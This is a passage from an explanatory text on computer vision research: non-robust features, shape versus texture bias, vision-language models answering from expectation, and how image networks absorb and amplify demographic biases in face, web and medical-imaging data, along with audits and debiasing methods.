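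Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", and to a person the labels looked random. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

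The new network can't have learned this from visible dogs and cats, since the visible content was unrelated to the label. In a harder version, every class got the label of the next one in the list, so the visible content was misleading and dogs were always labeled "frogs". The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly. The faint patterns that made the first network predict a class must therefore also occur in unaltered photographs of that class.

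This doesn't account for every adversarial example. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran presented image alterations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples exploit mere defects.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, part of a network's evidence for "cat" can be a pattern people can't see, and an explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers leaves out something the network used. A better heatmap can't solve this, because a complete explanation would have to include the pattern, which has no name and looks like noise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the network is trained differently. One way is adversarial training, which keeps altering the training images so that fragile patterns stop lowering the loss. It usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because the network gives up cues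 that helped.

These patterns are also hard to place in the argument about causes, because they may come from the animal, for example from a regularity in its fur, or from the camera and image compression. The experiment shows only that they predict the labels of photographs from the same collection.

### Silhouettes, textures and tiled pictures

Much of this evidence comes from older networks. A broader comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that differed in design and training.

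Researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its usual outline. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that AI took for a "crossword puzzle".

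Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the gap as structural and says that more data or larger models won't close it. The comparison can't establish this, because existing networks differ in design, size and training pictures all at once. Nearly all of them also learned mostly from photographs, whereas people grow up with shadows, cartoons and road signs. Voss also reports the paper's leading hypothesis, that the gap comes from standard training on large collections of images, which would make it a matter of data.

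In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues more narrowly that convolutional networks without feedback are biased toward texture by design, and that more data won't change this. The retrained ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with this claim, since its preference reversed while its design stayed the same. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) also got networks to rely on shape by changing their visual input during training to imitate how human vision develops from infancy. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that simple networks without feedback can join small line fragments into outlines.

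Kayyam could answer that preferring shape is different from perceiving it well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of the elephant-skin test, which measures shape only relative to texture. A network that is bad at both could still get a high score for shape. The paper instead uses pairs of pictures built from the same patches, arranged to show, for example, a rabbit in one and a wolf in the other. Texture can't distinguish the two pictures because their patches are identical, and a network gets credit only if it names both correctly. Of the 86 networks tested, foundation models such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 did best.

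Scale seems to help on other tests too. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks highly fragmented black-and-white pictures of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels. An earlier paper from the same group, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reported that most of the networks barely beat chance, but those trained on about five billion images began to approach people. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time on pictures with conflicting cues. People chose it 96% of the time, and ResNet-50 22%.

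I would not generalize from the silhouette result to shape as a whole, since an outline is only one source of information about shape.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that shading and inner contours also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. It studies these cues using 120,000 images of three-dimensional models with substituted textures.

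### Answering from expectation

Vision-language models have another source of shortcuts, because their language component has learned from text what the world is usually like. A model asked how many legs a pictured dog has can answer "four" without counting them.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They edited pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo, and asked leading models of the time to count the legs or stripes. The models did well on the unedited versions but averaged 17% accuracy on the edited ones. About three quarters of their wrong answers were the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the familiar setting helped trigger the expected answer.

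Other researchers remove the image. In 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a college-level test about images, without seeing any of them. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that when a question implied that an image was attached and there was none, newer models often described the missing image in detail, including signs of disease in nonexistent medical scans. They also scored well on several benchmarks without the images, but their scores fell when the researchers told them there was no image and asked them to guess.

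A good score without images mainly points to a fault in the benchmark, because its questions can be answered from their text alone. The model might still use an image when it has one. The five-legged dog is better evidence about whether it does, because the model was given an image that contradicted the expectation that dogs have four legs.

Models have improved since Vo and colleagues' test, and the best ones rarely answered wrong on a single try in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Miscounting was still a common mistake there, though the exam didn't separate miscounts caused by expectation from other kinds.

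### Retraining only the last layer

A network that gives the wrong answer on an unusual background may not have learned the object, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a simple way to tell these cases apart.

Waterbirds is a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. An ordinary network did well on average but was right only about 75% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. Researchers then froze every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features below it, and trained a new last layer on a small set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. Accuracy on the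 worst combination rose to about 93%.

Since the earlier layers hadn't changed, they must already have contained the information that distinguishes the birds. The original last layer had given too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, and they could often recover the harder half from networks whose answers had depended on the easy one. So in these cases the networks had learned both the object and its correlates, but the training data favored the correlates. This may also help explain why it has been so hard to improve on ordinary training with invariant training.

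The result has limits. The Waterbirds network was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so it may have learned to recognize birds before it was trained on the biased pictures. A network trained from scratch on X-rays has no such advantage. Finding the information in a layer also doesn't show that the original network used it. Finally, researchers have to identify the shortcut before they can collect balanced pictures. For the COVID-19 networks, that would have meant X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, which the early training sets lacked.

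## How networks absorb human biases and stereotypes

Balancing the pictures fixed the Waterbirds network because nobody disputes which bird a picture shows. Bias is harder to fix in networks trained on pictures of people. The training pictures may not represent most of the people the network will later see, and their labels may record somebody's opinion of a person, which gradient descent fits just as it would fit a fact.

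### Who is in the pictures

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to measure the services' accuracy for them. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, compared with 59.4% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

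The table shows error rates from 2017, except in the last column. That column gives the error rate for darker-skinned women when Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
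| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The usual explanation is that the services learned from too few darker-skinned women. Training lowers the average loss, and a rare group has little effect on that average. In a training set with the same mix of people as IJB-A, an improvement for lighter-skinned men would lower the average loss 13.5 times as much as an equal improvement for darker-skinned women. The explanation is plausible, but the companies didn't disclose their training data.

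Microsoft's service misclassified only darker-skinned women in the South African portraits, which had consistent poses and lighting, so poor photographs are not the main reason for the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin color might not be the cause either, because it could go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested this by changing the skin color in photographs, which made little difference. Cropping out the hair didn't explain the gap either. The remaining evidence suggested that the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered, and the classifiers treated makeup as a strong sign of a woman.

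The 2018 results show that companies can reduce such errors quickly once somebody publishes them. But Amazon's service, which was not in the first audit, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women in the same retest. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's services and an open-source classifier on another set of faces and found that all three were still least accurate for African-American women.

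### What labelers were asked to judge

More pictures don't help when a label names a trait that no picture can show. The full ImageNet collection had 2,832 categories of people, which its creators took from WordNet, a database of English words. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen drew attention to categories such as "kleptomaniac" and "loser". Labelers can't see kleptomania in a photograph, so they can only judge whether the person looks like their idea of a kleptomaniac.

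In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), a team that included ImageNet's creators then judged 1,593 of the dataset's categories of people offensive or sensitive and found that only 158 of the other 1,239 were easy to picture. Most ImageNet classifiers never learned these labels, because the standard 1,000-category version includes only three kinds of people: scuba divers, grooms and baseball players.

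Some datasets are designed to record opinions about people. ChaLearn, an organizer of machine learning contests, published 10,000 short YouTube clips of people talking to a camera. Online workers watched pairs of clips and answered questions such as which speaker seemed friendlier or whom they would rather invite to a job interview. The organizers turned these choices into scores, though nobody had interviewed the speakers or observed them at work. In 2017, contestants built systems to predict the interview score and explain it.

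*Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' later analysis of the scores, reports that the workers tended to favor women and white people and to rate Black people lower, though the effects were modest. Suppose the workers rate Black speakers 0.05 lower than white speakers who behave identically. A network that ignores race must mispredict the scores of at least one group, so training pushes it to use race or something correlated with race. The usual test can't detect this problem because the test labels come from the same workers, so a network with the same bias scores better.

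Such data can still be useful for studying prejudice. *Deep Models of Superficial Face Judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) used more than a million ratings of artificial faces on 34 attributes, such as trustworthiness. Its network predicts how people judge a face, which is a legitimate subject for science, but its output would be misleading as a measure of whether someone is trustworthy.

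Medical labels can also depend on who is in the picture. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) studied labels for visible signs of skin disease. Among pictures of the same disease, the odds that labelers recorded redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. For example, if they recorded redness in 60% of the pictures of light skin, they would record it in about 20% of the pictures of dark skin. A network given no information about skin type reproduced most of the difference on new pictures, with a ratio of 0.25. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a label can correctly describe what is visible and still miss the patient's inflammation.

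### What captions and web pictures put together

Training without labels removes the labelers' opinions but not the stereotypes in the choice of pictures. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-training Contain Human-like Biases*, studied two networks that had learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. They adapted a test from psychology that measures how closely people associate two ideas. To find out whether a network associates men with careers and women with family, they compared its vectors for pictures of all four. For each picture w of a person, they calculated

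s(w) = average cos(w, career pictures) − average cos(w, family pictures)

They then subtracted the average of s for women from the average for men and divided by the standard deviation of s across all the people. If the averages are 0.10 for men and −0.04 for women and the standard deviation is 0.12, the result is 1.17, a large association. The method reproduced eight biases that psychologists had documented in people, including some about race and gender.

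Steed and Caliskan also had one of the networks complete pictures of people from their faces. It had been trained on pictures that nobody had labeled "woman" or "bikini" for it. Yet 52.5% of the bodies it generated for women's faces wore a bikini or a low-cut top, while 42.5% of those for men's faces wore a suit or other work clothes. The experiment used only a few faces.

Networks trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, also learn associations from the captions. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, its researchers audited the network by having it match photographs of faces with a list of categories, some of them insulting. CLIP matched about 14% of the photographs of Black people with a nonhuman category such as "gorilla", compared with less than 8% for every other group. It matched 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women with words such as "thief" or "criminal".

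OpenAI didn't publish CLIP's training data, so outside researchers have studied LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned web images. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found that even innocuous search terms about women or ethnic groups returned pornographic pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to mark 276 million people or groups of people in the collection. Men, and people who appeared to be Black or Middle Eastern, occurred disproportionately often with content about crime. The researchers could predict 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion from how often words and genders occurred together in the collection.

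### How guessing amplifies a bias

A network can exaggerate a pattern in its training data even when the labels are correct. Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and in 30% of the pictures, of women and men alike, nobody can make out the cook's sex. A model gets the clear pictures right and always guesses the likelier answer, "woman", on the rest. It labels as women

0.70 × 2/3 + 0.30 = 77%

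of the cooks. All its mistakes are about men, since it labels 30% of the male cooks as women and none of the female cooks as men.

Guessing this way is the most accurate policy and gets 90% of the answers right. A model that guessed "woman" at random two times in three would keep the share at 67%, but would get only 87% right. The amplification comes from turning probabilities into single answers. If the model output a 67% probability of "woman" for each unclear picture, its average over all pictures would still be 67%. Giving no answer for the unclear pictures would avoid both the mistakes and the amplification.

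Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found a larger effect in a real system that described who was doing what in a photograph. About 67% of the cooks in its training pictures were women, but the system labeled 84% of the cooks in test pictures as women. In the simple model above, the system would have to guess on about half of the pictures to produce that result. They then adjusted the system's answers as a group to keep the proportions close to those in the training data. This reduced amplification by 40.5% in that task with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the adjustment aimed to match the training data, it left the original imbalance in place.

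### Race in X-rays

People can see the associations in pictures of cooks, but networks can recognize a patient's race in medical images from patterns that experts don't see.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On the measure used for the COVID-19 networks, where guessing gives 0.5, they scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, even at hospitals that had not supplied the training images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, later found that three experienced radiologists predicted race only slightly better than guessing on 480 chest X-rays.

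Gichoya and colleagues tested possible cues to race separately. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from the images barely affected the networks' performance. The networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognize any anatomy. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. A heatmap is little help in identifying the cue because the cue is present nearly everywhere in the image.

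Later work suggests that networks can predict race from how hospitals take and process the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, which showed that a network can predict race from the number of pixels at each gray level, without their positions. A 2024 study by Lotter found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the machine takes the image, contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words, also attributes race prediction largely to causes outside the body.

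Which cues networks use to predict race from medical images is not fully settled. Gichoya and colleagues found that race prediction still worked within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment, though staff can use different settings on the same machine. The cue may also vary with the kind of image. In heart scans, a network recognized whether patients identified as Black or white with up to 96% accuracy. It drew on fat under the skin and image artifacts rather than on the heart, according to *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans* (Lee, 2025). For slides of skin tissue, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) names pigmentation as a plausible cue.

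### Whether recognizing race changes the diagnosis

A network that diagnoses disease might use race as a shortcut. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that networks wrongly classified some groups of patients, including Black patients, as healthy more often than others. Such a mistake can leave a sick person without treatment.

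Unequal error rates between racial groups don't prove that a network used race. In a large collection of chest X-rays from Boston, 27% of the images of white patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of those of Black patients, and the groups also differed in age. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled the test images to balance such differences, which reduced the gap in error rates. They also stress that a network's last layer may ignore information about race in its earlier layers.

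Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found evidence that the demographic information in a network's features contributes to unequal error rates. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images and measured how well each network's features predicted demographic traits. Networks whose features predicted race better also had larger racial gaps in how often they missed fluid around the lungs, with a correlation of 0.71. But networks that differ in one respect usually differ in others, so the correlation could have another cause.

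A more direct test is to remove the information and see what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with six foundation models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, leaving the models' weights unchanged. For each patient trait, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from that trait, then trained a new linear classifier for each diagnosis.

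| Trait | How well the features predict it | Average drop in diagnostic score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

In both columns, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features contained a lot of linear information about race, but the classifiers barely needed it. Diagnostic scores still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, about 46 times the drop from removing this information. That gap varied with how common each finding was in each group.

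This is better evidence than the correlation about whether a network uses race, but it covers a narrower case. A more flexible network could still predict race from the altered features, with a score of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also applied simple classifiers to general-purpose features, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks to find particular diseases, so shortcuts had more opportunity to form.

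Patients can be worse off even if a network doesn't use their race. Yang, Liu and colleagues studied CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from X-rays and their written reports. It was about as accurate as radiologists overall, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In a further check that included CheXzero, Kim and colleagues again found that removing race had little effect. A hospital that only deleted the racial information might therefore leave the gap unchanged.

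A network made fairer at one hospital may not stay fair at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared networks' fairness on the original images with their fairness on images from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of disease and patient trait. In five of these, networks that were fairer on the original images tended to be less fair on the new ones.

Sutariya and Petersen tried a simpler remedy, cropping each image to the lungs, but its benefit in their test was small. On X-rays from another hospital, the score for predicting race from a diagnostic network's features fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic score fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. On the original hospital's images, cropping didn't reduce race prediction, and the average difference in diagnostic scores between groups rose slightly.

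### Does the bias come from the data or the design?

In 2020, a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed this to the training pictures, most of which showed white people. Timnit Gebru objected that the harm machine learning does can't be reduced to biased datasets. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argued that choices about the model also determine which people its errors affect.

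The choice of remedy depends partly on where the bias comes from. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites Chen and colleagues' argument that developers who lack examples should collect more rather than constrain the model. The LAION result supports this focus on data, since simple counts of what occurred together predicted most of the variation in gender bias.

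Training on equal numbers of pictures of women and men does not always prevent gender bias. The same paper cites a Pew Research Center study in which every model was more accurate for one gender, even though all had learned from equal numbers of each. The data could still be the cause, since the pictures of one gender may have been more varied. That explanation is harder to apply to *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which found that models could amplify associations with gender even when every label occurred equally often with men and women.

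Experiments that keep the data fixed provide the clearest evidence for the role of design. OpenAI's researchers added the category "child" to the list they had given CLIP. Among children aged three to nine, the share that CLIP matched with a criminal or nonhuman category fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, although neither the weights nor the training data had changed. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues removed most of the weights from networks that recognized blond hair. Overall accuracy barely changed, but errors rose disproportionately for underrepresented groups, such as blond men, who appeared in fewer than 1% of the training pictures.

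Data and design can also interact. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP-style models trained on 400 million and 2 billion LAION images. The extra data raised the probability of labeling a Black man "criminal" by 65% in the larger networks and lowered it by 20% in the smaller ones. LeCun is right that many associations come from the data, but the data alone doesn't determine how strongly a finished system acts on them.

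### Finding and removing stereotyped features

Interpretability researchers have looked for these associations inside networks. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues examined CLIP's neurons using feature visualization and images that strongly activated them. A neuron for the Middle East also responded to terrorism, and one for immigration also responded to Latin America. Another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

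These neurons are evidence that CLIP learned the associations, and researchers found them without having to guess each association in advance. To find out how much such neurons affect CLIP's answers, researchers have to switch them off.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, did this with features from a sparse autoencoder. Their method, DebiasLens, trains the autoencoder on faces or captions without demographic labels. It then uses such labels to look for features that are active for at least 90% of one group but fall short of that threshold for every other group. From these it picks the one with the highest average activation in each group. It sets the chosen features to zero, rebuilds CLIP's activations and mixes the result v̂ with the original v:

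v′ = α v̂ + (1 − α) v

To measure bias, An and colleagues asked CLIP for pictures that matched neutral descriptions, such as "A photo of a CEO", from a large collection of faces. For each group, they compared its share of the top 1,000 pictures with an equal share and took the largest value:

skew = 100 × ln(actual share / equal share)

For descriptions of occupations, CLIP's average skew was 33.5, which corresponds to about 70% of the pictures showing one gender. Changing CLIP's text features lowered the skew to 16.2 (about 59%), and changing its image features lowered it to 21.5 (about 62%).

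Stronger changes to the image features had a serious side effect. The accuracy column is for ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories.

| Share of rebuilt features (α) | Gender skew | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% |
| 1.0 | 10.6 | 59.1% |

In a control experiment, switching off random features reduced the skew almost as much as switching off the gender features. With α at 0.6, the skew was 13.9 with the gender features off and 14.1 with random features off. At full strength, the results were 10.5 and 10.6. Nearly all of the improvement in the image features therefore came from replacing CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which may have lost information about gender along with much else. The rule for selecting gender features may also be too loose, since a feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men satisfies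 it.

The evidence is better for other traits. At full strength, switching off the race features reduced racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 when random features were switched off. Switching off the age features reduced age skew from 90.1 to 72.7, but it raised racial skew to 63.0. An and colleagues found that many of the age features were more active for one gender. In CLIP's text encoder, by contrast, switching off gender features affected gender bias and almost nothing else.

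Other methods can remove bias without identifying readable features. For occupations, one called Bend-VLM reached a skew of 10.2, lower than any version of DebiasLens. Another, which removes a biased direction from the text features, raised the skew for stereotyped descriptions from 32.5 to 52.0. When DebiasLens changed the text features, it had the lowest skew of all the methods compared for adjectives (7.1, against 8.9 for the next best) and stereotypes (8.1, against 9.1 for Bend-VLM). For activities, as for occupations, other methods did better. Readable features make side effects easier to investigate, but they haven't consistently made bias removal more effective.

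Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to image generators, for example in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). An and colleagues also tested DebiasLens on the vision-language model InternVL2. It reduced by 40% to 50% the rate at which the model's answers differed significantly between pictures of men and women, but average performance on general tests fell by 4 to 10 points.

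### Recent audits

Audits need pictures of many kinds of people, and researchers have often taken these from the web without asking. In November 2025, a Sony AI project led by Alice Xiang released FHIBE, a test set of more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes it as the first public, globally diverse set of its kind made with the consent of the people pictured. The participants described their own ancestry and pronouns, so labelers didn't have to guess. The set also records cameras and surroundings, so testers can check whether an apparent effect of skin color comes from the lighting (Hutiri and Hoag, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, 2025).

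The accompanying paper in *Nature* reported that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", partly because their hairstyles vary more. This could help explain why equal numbers of pictures don't guarantee equal accuracy. When the researchers asked the vision-language model BLIP-2 neutral questions about people's occupations, it sometimes described them as sex workers, drug dealers or thieves, and did so more often for some ancestry and pronoun groups. When they asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin.

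BLIP-2 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. An and colleagues tested InternVL2, a 2024 model, with pictures and questions that often had no definite answer, in which case the correct response was "cannot be determined". The model answered 83.8% of the questions about gender correctly, but only 43.1% of those about age.

FHIBE's size also limits what it can detect, because it has an average of only about 25 people per country. If a model fails on 10% of people from one country and 20% of people from another, the expected result is two or three failures in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger groups would help, but even at its present size the dataset was difficult and expensive to create, according to a summary from Nature Asia.
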